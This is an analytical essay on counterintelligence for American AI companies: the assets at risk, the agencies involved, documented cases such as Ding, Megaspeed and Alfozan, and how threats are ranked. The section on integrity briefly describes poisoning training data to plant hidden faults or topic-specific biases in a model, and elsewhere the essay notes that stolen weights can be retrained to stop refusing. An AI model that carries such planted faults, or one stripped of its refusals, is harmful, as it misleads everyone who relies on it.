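# Counterintelligence for AI: Concentrating on One Principal Adversary or Covering Several

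## What counterintelligence for AI protects and who does it

Counterintelligence for AI is the work of stopping foreign intelligence services from stealing advanced artificial intelligence or tampering with it. Government agencies such as the FBI do part of this work, and the companies that build the systems do a growing share. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said of American AI laboratories in December 2026 that foreign services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026).

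No agency or company has enough people to watch every foreign service and every route of attack. A government therefore has to decide how much effort to devote to its principal adversary, the foreign state it judges to be its most serious intelligence threat. Concentration means directing most resources against that state, while coverage means spreading them to provide some defence against each of several adversaries and routes of attack. Most of the published argument about this choice is American, and the principal adversary in it is usually China, though a Chinese official using the term would mean the United States.

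### How it differs from security

The standard American definition of counterintelligence comes from Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs the country's intelligence agencies. It covers information and activity to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against espionage", sabotage and other intelligence activities on behalf of foreign powers. Baker (2018) took this definition as the starting point for *Artificial Intelligence*, the opening post of a series for the legal site Lawfare. Only "protect" describes what a guard does, while the other four verbs need an opponent to act on. A deception, for example, has to suit the habits and gaps in knowledge of a particular intelligence service.

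Security guards an asset against anyone. If a company lets only a dozen people copy the file that holds its best model, the model becomes harder to steal, whether the thief is a Chinese intelligence officer, a Russian hacker, a commercial rival or an angry employee. The company does not need to know which of them will try. The definition of "AI security" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) likewise covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment, without specifying an attacker. The whole memorandum, which President Trump issued in June 2026, names no foreign country.

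Counterintelligence officers instead start by asking who works for a given intelligence service, what its government has asked it to get, and whom it has already recruited. According to Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, they can use the answers to turn the service's agents into double agents, get the State Department to expel its diplomats, expose an operation publicly, or quietly warn the person it is trying to recruit. Arrest is another option, but often not the best one.

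This kind of knowledge does not transfer well. Someone who has spent ten years learning how China's Ministry of State Security picks and approaches its recruits will know rather little about how a Russian or Saudi service does it. A source inside one service warns of that service's operations and learns of another's only by luck. Such a source is an adversary-specific measure, which works mainly against a single state, while the rule about who may copy the file is a shared defence, which works against any attacker.

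The choice between concentration and coverage follows from that difference. A government has to divide its money for adversary-specific work among countries, and a Mandarin-speaking investigator assigned to Chinese recruitment is not available for other work. Spending on shared defences needs no such division, because the same measures protect against every adversary. A government that relied on shared defences alone would hardly face the choice, but it would know nothing about its opponents, which is why no serious service works that way.

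### What there is to steal or spoil

Baker suggested that officials draw up a "heat map" of AI that lists the assets needing protection, how vulnerable each one is and what gaps remain. He added that officials could never be sure whether they or their adversaries better understood what mattered. His own 2018 list covered processors, software, sensors and data, as well as the money and scarce talent needed to use them. By 2026, much of the value was concentrated in a few very large models.

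The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, spends enormous sums to produce them, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training. A thief can also run the model privately, where no provider can see the questions or close the account, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. But a large model needs a lot of computing power to run at scale, so stolen weights are worth more to a state that has the chips. They also lose value as newer models appear.

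Training methods keep their value longer. These are the recipes, code and experimental results, including failures, that a company uses to build its next model. Stolen research lets a rival close a technological gap without spending the money and time to do the work itself, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Someone can carry this research out in a notebook or in memory, but a thief needs capable engineers to use it.

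Counterintelligence for chips protects the ability to produce computing power at all. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, calls computing power China's main chokepoint. Feith, who testified as a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the leading American AI chips were roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He also cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei may produce only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Stealing a chip design would not be enough to close that gap, because manufacturing depends on machines and know-how that few firms have. Feith therefore counts TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, among the targets. Neither company is American, so the United States cannot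 protect this manufacturing ability by itself.

Data centres matter partly because they hold the model weights. An intruder who controls the servers, or the firmware inside them, may be able to reach everything else. Feith worries more about sabotage through the data centres' power equipment. On 22 July 2026 a routine fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand to switch from the grid to backup generators. Voltage and frequency swung as far away as Chicago, but there was no blackout. Feith infers that an adversary with remote control of enough batteries and inverters could cause such a switch on purpose. His inference is physically sound, but it is much less certain how many devices a foreign state could command at once, and the July fault provides no evidence on that.

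Counterintelligence also covers staff, who know the methods and hold the passwords. Insider threat is the usual term for harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether a foreign service has recruited or coerced that person or the person acts alone. Unlike a single break-in, a recruited employee gives a service continuing access and can explain what the files mean. Recruiters seldom start by asking for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), says the first contact may come at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app.

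An attacker can sabotage a model's integrity without taking anything. The NSA's page for its *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the aim of its work as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". By altering training data or code, an attacker could give a model a hidden fault, or a bias that appears only on certain subjects. The attacker would gain influence over everyone who later relies on the model, including the armed forces. The owner would be left with a damaged model and may not know it, whereas theft of a file would at least leave them with a working original.

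Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so it requires no break-in. The American agencies that accuse Chinese companies of abusing it accept that it is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News noted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The dispute is over developers who do it covertly and against the provider's terms, sending vast numbers of questions to a stronger model through accounts that hide their identity. The White House official Michael Kratsios said in April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" is fair because a distilled model imitates answers and may or may not acquire the abilities behind them.

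### The American agencies

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, with powers to investigate, search, eavesdrop and arrest. In 2019 its Counterintelligence Division had one branch for China and another for all other countries, including Russia, so the bureau was already organized around a ranking of threats. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates the agencies and helps set their common priorities. The CIA works abroad, where it tries to recruit people inside foreign services who can reveal what those services are seeking and who is working for them.

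The NSA founded its AI Security Center in September 2023 to find and counter weaknesses in AI systems together with industry, universities and selected foreign partners. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and the NSA now calls the center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The agency does much more than protect the laboratories. Its director decides which models qualify for a voluntary government testing scheme, and its deputy director said in August that the NSA wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

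The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees companies and universities cleared for classified work and counts foreign attempts to obtain what they hold. It identified roughly 2,900 such attempts in the 2025 fiscal year, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Over the same period, the suspicious contacts those organisations reported fell from about 32,000 to a little over 22,000, perhaps because they have become better at filtering out harmless ones, or perhaps because they report less. These figures are a poor gauge of the danger to AI because they cover cleared defence contractors and universities of every kind and exclude laboratories without a clearance.

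### Why the work reaches into private companies

Baker complained in 2018 that the protection of AI from foreign spies had "received remarkably little attention". He treated it as a classic counterintelligence problem in a new setting and warned that "there are too many adversaries and too much to protect." An early article in War on the Rocks also called for a strategy. According to a summary by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, it described the United States as "woefully unprepared" and named two adversaries, Russia and China. In 2023, when the NSA opened its centre for AI security, Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* quoted a news report that said an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

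Former officials were still making the same complaint in July 2026, when the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the long campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people inside American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking at the frontier companies. Defense One noted that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

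Feith's testimony has the fullest account of why the old arrangements no longer fit. During the Cold War, and even after 2001, much of the country's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories, classified programmes and a fairly small circle of defence contractors, so counterintelligence officers knew where to focus. Now a very large share of it belongs to AI laboratories, chip factories, cloud platforms and startups, whose employees constantly travel, publish, change jobs and deal with outside contractors. That openness helps the companies innovate, but it also enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the people, systems, suppliers and places through which an attacker could get in.

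A young company can become strategically important within months, because a prototype starts working or a new material turns out to matter for missiles. Feith calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which a foreign intelligence service has good reason to spy on the company. The US government has no systematic way of noticing when this happens. Officials tend to hear of such a company when it wins a defence contract, or after somebody has already broken in. Feith proposes that the government watch for companies crossing the threshold and offer them proportionate help, starting with threat intelligence, a named contact and a voluntary security assessment. Companies that later receive classified information or sensitive contracts would face stronger obligations.

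He does not say how anyone would recognise the threshold, and a workable test would be hard to write. The threshold also depends on which government is spying, and in Feith's testimony that is always Beijing. But a state with plenty of chips and few researchers might go after a company's engineers first, while a state without chips might have little use for weights it cannot run. A company can therefore become worth spying on for one intelligence service before it does for another, so a government that judges the threshold by a single adversary's interests will miss some of the companies that cross it.

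Frontier AI companies are widely recognized as worth spying on, and they have begun to hire accordingly. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions in 2026 up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to data that Ma reports from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Many of the candidates gained their experience in government, and one security executive says that demand for people with relevant experience already exceeds supply. A company that outbids the FBI for an experienced officer therefore gains protection at the government's expense and does not necessarily increase the total.

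Companies also protect themselves unevenly, and the government has limited means of making them do more. The June memorandum told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and the help on offer includes threat intelligence and staff vetting. After the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) argued in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* that Congress should investigate other companies at risk of espionage and push them to strengthen their defences. Huang says he does not share the officials' suspicion, and Beijing calls it unsubstantiated.

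American AI companies face threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as from China, according to a New York Times investigation that IANS summarised in December 2026. Each of these attackers can use a network intrusion, a recruited employee, a supplier or a block of disguised accounts. When defenders close one route, an attacker may move to another or work through an intermediary, a response known as displacement. A government has a fixed amount of money and number of experienced people in any given year, so it must decide how much to devote to measures that work only against the principal adversary, how much to measures against the other states, and how much to defences that would stop any attacker.

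## What has been attempted against AI companies

The public evidence of attempts against AI companies varies in strength. A few cases have ended in convictions. Others rest on charges that have not yet gone to trial, accusations from officials who have not published their evidence, newspaper reports based on unnamed sources, or companies' own accounts of attacks on them. China comes up more often than any other country. But in the best-known conviction, prosecutors proved less about the Chinese state than they had argued, and several of the other cases involve Russians, North Koreans and a Saudi engineer.

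### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. The Mountain View Voice described the secrets as concerning the hardware and software that allow Google's supercomputing data centre to train and run large AI models. The charges did not concern model weights.

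Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, and he continued for about a year.

In November 2023, Ding pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing, The Wire China (2026) reported from his trial. Google did not yet know about the company. According to the indictment, its security staff noticed in early December that he was uploading files from China, and he told them he only wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. He then downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google learned of the Beijing pitch at the end of December. It then locked his laptop, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads,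 the first of which was about nineteen months old.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both offences cover the theft of commercial secrets, but economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and it carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count instead of ten. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he proposed to help China reach "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". The U.S. Department of Justice said the trial evidence also showed that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer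 and custom chips.

Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended, during the relevant period, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, Business Today (2026) reported. The timing may have helped the defence, since Ding did most of the copying months before he sought backers in Beijing. On the seven remaining counts, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the figure as $2,500.

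An FBI official called the January verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. IANS repeated that description in December without mentioning the judge's ruling, so readers may well believe that the conviction still stands. Legally, Ding is a thief who wanted to start a company. The judge found too little proof of intent, but the Chinese state may still have stood to benefit. If no intelligence officer directed him, though, an American source inside China's Ministry of State Security would probably never have heard of him. Closer monitoring of what staff upload to personal accounts could have stopped him in 2022, whatever country he had in mind.

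### Distillation and phishing from China

In February 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation of covert distillation. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders cannot check this claim without Anthropic's logs.

The two figures imply an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a single account would not necessarily look unusual. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts share payment details, timing or phrasing. The evidence of distillation is therefore in a private firm's billing and usage records.

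The US government took up the accusation in April 2026, when a White House memorandum from Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, issued a joint advisory about campaigns they called China-based. Official backing adds some weight, because the agencies can draw on intelligence that a company lacks. But they may also be relying partly on the companies' own logs, so the three accusations may not be independent. "China-based" describes where the developers are and doesn't establish that the Chinese government was involved, since a Chinese company has an obvious commercial reason to copy a stronger American model cheaply, with or without its government's encouragement.

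Hackers have also targeted people who advise on AI policy. The security company Proofpoint said in October 2026 that a group it calls TA419 had regularly tried to steal emails from AI experts at think tanks, universities and other organisations (AsiaOne, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). The hackers posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to get the experts' passwords (Stan, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, 2026). Proofpoint describes the group as aligned with China, which is a weaker claim than saying that a particular agency runs it. These experts rarely hold model weights or training code, but their emails may reveal what the US government is about to restrict.

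### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the chips

In October 2026, The New York Times reported that the United States had identified Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as a Chinese intelligence asset, and that surveillance of her had picked up Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips. Jensen Huang first described their contact as normal dealings with a customer and acknowledged an affair only after that report. By early November, the Republican leaders of three House committees had asked him to explain himself, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).

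Most of what the public knows about the intelligence comes from unnamed people who described classified reports to the Times. Their account appears in *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of an article from 22 November. They said Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. Megaspeed was acquiring chips during at least part of that time. Some went to data centres in South-East Asia that served Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, and officials suspect others reached China in breach of American export controls. The intelligence includes shipping records. In December US officials also linked other Megaspeed executives to the ministry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Megaspeed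 executives linked to Chinese spy agency, US officials say*.

China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now. If so, about a year of the reported contacts with the ministry took place after she left.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I never provided sensitive or confidential information to her" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said he had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" where Nvidia stood in geopolitics. Under questioning, he accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers (Mollman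 and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Alice Huang may have been reporting to Chinese intelligence without Jensen Huang's knowledge, and smugglers may have moved chips through Megaspeed's network without his help. Nobody has shown publicly that the relationship itself yielded anything, whether a secret, a favourable allocation of chips or a willingness to overlook a suspicious order. American officials believe Jensen Huang was the target of an intelligence operation, and the published evidence supports that belief better than it supports any claim about what the operation achieved.

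The affair also complicates the argument for concentrating on China. American agencies were already doing so, but their knowledge did not protect Nvidia because no one passed it on to the company. They knew about the contacts and were intercepting her communications, yet no one gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, the standard private warning to someone a foreign service appears to be cultivating. Advisers told President Trump at least twice about her links and her closeness to Huang. Officials interviewed by the Times said Trump played down the concern and made clear that he did not want to intervene, because he regarded Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy.

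Huang resigned in November. The Times article says he stepped down after the paper reported another affair, with a subordinate, but Deeks and Eichensehr attribute his resignation to the spying allegations. The board at first refused to bring him back, but reinstated him at Trump's urging before the end of the month. By then the scandal had opened the way to tighter export controls on chips, including a rule on renting them remotely.

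### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and dealings with the government. Security footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer employed by OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. These details come from the complaint as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

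The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, an offence that requires no link to any government. But in announcing the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

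Later filings gave that suspicion some basis. Prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). They said he had planned to fly there too (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said his one-way ticket was prepaid (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

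Alfozan is so far the only person charged, and only with eavesdropping. He has pleaded not guilty and was released in late November on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors then asked the court to revoke. They say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them. According to the defence, prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, and the government pays for many citizens to travel and study abroad, so contact with the family is weak evidence of espionage. Airline tickets from a military official are harder to explain, though a family connection might account for them.

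If he was working for Saudi Arabia, an American security partner, the case would fit poorly with a strategy built around hostile states. OpenAI found the device without having to determine whether he was.

### Russian surveillance and North Korean job applicants

The most prominent Russian case in the record is that of Igor D'iu, 25, whom a federal grand jury indicted in November 2026. Prosecutors allege that handlers recruited him over Telegram and sent him to watch employees of a Silicon Valley company. The indictment does not name the firm, but Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, identifies it from the description as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and other customers. An FBI assistant director said the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" him.

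The alleged methods were crude. D'iu flew from Istanbul to Mexico City and crossed the southern border illegally. He sat in coffee shops near the company's Palo Alto offices and photographed people's laptop screens. His handlers also told him to leave his own laptop at chosen spots near the company so they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information from nearby employees. In September he followed a female employee for nearly 30 miles, until she sought help from a police patrol car. The FBI later recovered $18,000 in cash and a notebook that listed ten employees' home addresses and assessed their strengths and weaknesses, according to Durns (2026), in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*. The notebook would have been useful for choosing whom to recruit or threaten.

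Palantir is not a frontier AI company, and the alleged motive had little to do with frontier models. Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) reports that D'iu's co-conspirators told him to gather information because Palantir supplied weapons used against Russia in Ukraine. If the allegations are true, Russia is willing to send a cheap and expendable agent to follow technology workers in California, and it could send the next one to target an AI laboratory. The case does not establish that Russia has tried to steal a leading model.

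North Koreans usually get into companies by being hired. They apply for remote IT jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities and send the wages to their government, which is under heavy sanctions. The employer mails a work laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it switched on, often alongside many others, while the worker logs in from abroad. In July 2025 a court sentenced one such helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison, more than eight times as long as Ding's sentence. The scheme had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

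Ordinary employers have hired large numbers of North Korean workers without knowing who they were. The main aim is money, but a worker with a company login can also read the company's files. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, and that one had reached export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to prepare for interviews and, once hired, to do the technical work. Better AI models make this route easier because an applicant no longer needs to be a competent programmer or to write good English. None of these accounts involves the theft of a frontier company's models.

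### Approaches to staff

The New York Times investigation of 2 December 2026 is the widest survey of the problem, and it named Russia, Gulf states and rival companies as well as China. According to IANS, its reporters read court records and spoke to more than 20 people, including security specialists, company staff and former law enforcement officials. The investigation is well sourced as a description of what people in the industry believe. The public criminal cases that fit its list of adversaries are weaker support for that list, since D'iu's case concerns a defence-software firm and prosecutors have not tied Alfozan's to a state.

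A target may learn little about who is behind an approach, as one episode in the Times report, summarised by IANS, shows. An engineer in Google's AI division said that a woman approached him at a New York gym. She claimed that her home town in California was a small place close to his own, and she later invited him to lunch not far from the hotel where he was staying. He reported her because something "felt off". Google's security team later told him that she was most likely a spy, and a second person confirmed his account to the newspaper. The published account does not name a country she worked for. A member of the same team estimated that suspected honey traps, meaning romantic or sexual approaches made to gain access or leverage, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate, and staff who have read about the Nvidia affair or received their employers' new advice on strangers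 will report more approaches than before.

Corporate competitors make it even harder to identify the adversary. A rival company may want the same training methods as a foreign government and may approach the same engineer, and defenders often cannot tell at the outset which of them is behind an approach. A foreign company may also pass what it gets to its own government or keep it for profit. That distinction was the central issue in Ding's trial, where a jury and a judge who heard the same evidence reached opposite conclusions.

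The Times also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft. The strike force had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. It worked on Ding's case, and the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division credited it by name when announcing his arrest in 2024. A White House official responded that the administration had taken a series of enforcement and counterintelligence actions, and in November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. A fall in prosecutions after such a change could mean fewer thefts or fewer people looking for them.

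### Stolen weights and undetected operations

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The 2026 cases above do not change that finding, because Ding took infrastructure documents, the distillation campaigns copied answers, and Megaspeed's alleged smuggling concerned hardware. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model did leak in March 2023, when someone posted them online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers, but this did not require a foreign service.

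The absence of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, and one that does may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not get into the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach only when the Times reported it more than a year later.

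The following table lists only attempts that were detected and then disclosed. It would not include an intelligence service's theft of a model if the theft left no trace or the victim kept it secret, and the most skilled services are the most likely to be missing. The number of entries for each country also depends on where investigators looked, so it is a poor measure of how much each country spies.

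| Actor | Route | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, for his own start-up in China | Employee copied files to a personal account | Conviction for trade-secret theft; judge set aside the espionage counts | 12 months in prison minus one day |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Distillation through about 24,000 accounts | Company statement by Anthropic; broader official accusations against China-based developers | White House memorandum and joint agency advisory |
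| TA419, a China-aligned hacking group | Phishing of AI policy experts | Company statement by Proofpoint | Public exposure |
| Alice Huang and others at Megaspeed, allegedly tied to China's Ministry of State Security | Personal relationship; suspected chip smuggling through intermediaries | Press reports citing US officials; China denies the allegation | Congressional inquiries; Justice Department official reports no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia |
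| Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national; no state named in the charge | Recording device in an OpenAI conference room | Criminal charge | Not-guilty plea; case pending |
| Igor D'iu, allegedly for Russia | Physical and electronic surveillance of Palantir staff | Criminal charge | Arrest in October 2026; case pending |
| North Korean remote workers | Jobs obtained under false identities | Conviction of an American helper; official accusations | Eight and a half years in prison for the helper |
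| Unidentified suspected spy | Approach to a Google AI engineer at a gym | Press report | Engineer reported her to Google |
| Hacker whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual | Intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system | Press report | No disclosure by the company for over a year |

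## How governments rank foreign intelligence threats

Analysts try to estimate how much harm each foreign intelligence service is likely to do. Even a complete count of attempts would not show which country is the most dangerous, because one theft of a frontier model's weights could do more harm than hundreds of clumsy approaches to engineers. Agencies keep their scoring secret, but most of the factors they estimate appear in the phrase "plans, intent, access, and capabilities" in the *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published for all American agencies.

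### Estimating the likely harm

Capability is what an intelligence service could do if it tried, given its hackers, recruiters and money. It usually takes years to build, but governments can now buy some of it. Casey (2024), then director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said commercial spyware "helps unsophisticated intelligence services to become serious threats".

Intent is what the service's government wants from a particular target. Casey thought China's intent was easy to read, because its industrial plans list the technologies in which it wants to lead. But intent can change within days. At the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia attacked the Californian satellite company Viasat because the Ukrainian army used its service to command troops. Viasat became a target because of its customer, and prosecutors allege the same motive for the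 surveillance of Palantir's staff. An AI company that sells to an army could become a higher priority for Russia for the same reason.

An intelligence service also needs access to its target through people, suppliers or businesses. According to Casey, Chinese law requires the country's companies to cooperate with its intelligence services without a warrant. A friendly state may have better access than a hostile one, since companies welcome its investors and engineers. Gulf sovereign wealth funds, for example, hold stakes in leading American AI companies, while Russia has nothing comparable. These investments are lawful and are not evidence of spying.

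The next factor is whether a foreign intelligence service can use what it steals. Russia has trouble buying advanced chips under sanctions, so it would probably gain less than China from copying a model's weights. Sabotage does not require the attacker to use anything afterwards. Casey stressed that the Russians who attacked Viasat were not after its technology or data, and their attack also affected more than 5,000 wind turbines in Germany.

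The last estimate is the loss to the victim if the operation succeeds. Multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the loss per success gives the expected yearly loss from each adversary. The figures below are invented, and the loss column accounts for what each state could do with its gains.

| Adversary | Attempts per year | Chance that each succeeds | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
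|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| State B | 20 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| State C | 1 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

State A is the most capable, State B the most active and State C the most damaging. A government that ranks by expected loss would put State C first. But if State C's chance of success were 2 per cent instead of 10, its expected loss would fall to 40 and State A would rank first. Analysts have no good way to tell 2 per cent from 10 for an operation that has never happened, so the ranking can depend on the estimate they know least about.

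American officials also name different countries for different kinds of threat. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains the remarks Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, made to the Senate that March. She called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. She described China and Russia as the most persistent and active cyber threats, but said the most dangerous threat from Russia was that a conflict such as the one in Ukraine might escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons. The only loss she gave in dollars was the $2 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers probably stole in 2025.

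Gabbard's statement about AI concerns the strength of China's AI industry, not the skill of its spies. A strong industry has engineers who can apply stolen methods, which makes those methods more useful, but it also has less need to steal. Iran shows how far the criteria can diverge. Gabbard said it was in active conflict with the United States, so its hostile intent was hardly in doubt, but she also judged that American-led strikes had left its government "largely degraded".

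### What the American documents rank

Several American documents bear on the order of threats, but none gives the public a single ranked list.

The National Intelligence Priorities Framework, in use since 2003, lists what the president wants US intelligence agencies to learn. It rates both countries and subjects within them. An April 2013 version, which Edward Snowden leaked and Der Spiegel described, used a scale from 1 (highest interest) to 5 (lowest) and gave German foreign policy a 3. Afghanistan and Pakistan were near the top, presumably because of war and terrorism, since neither was a leading thief of American technology. A high rating therefore does not mean that a country spies a lot on the United States.

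The US intelligence agencies' budget request for 2013, also leaked by Snowden, gave counterintelligence its own list of priority targets: China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Israel. Israel is a close partner of the United States, so American officials were ranking intelligence services by what they did, not only by whether their governments were hostile.

The most important threat list for counterintelligence today is probably in the National Threat Identification and Prioritization Assessment, which a 2002 law requires. Only a few lines of it are public, including a definition of a foreign intelligence entity that covers terrorists, criminal organisations and foreign companies as well as state services. On 17 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden endorsed the most recent assessment known to the public. A newer classified version may exist, but if it does not,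 the official ranking is older than the boom that made AI companies such attractive targets.

The 2024 strategy builds on that assessment. It names four states but varies their order, putting Russia before China in the introduction and the passage on hacking, and China before Russia in the description of the threat. That description calls the two "the most significant intelligence threats" without ranking one above the other. The strategy singles out one state only on the theft of technology, where it calls China "the country of greatest concern". Its nine goals concern kinds of activity and things to protect, such as supply chains and critical technology, and none is specific to a country. The strategy does not specify how much more effort China deserves than Russia.

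The strategy was meant to last three years, until mid-2027. The NCSC, which Casey used to run, still featured it on its website in September 2026, and no successor strategy has appeared publicly.

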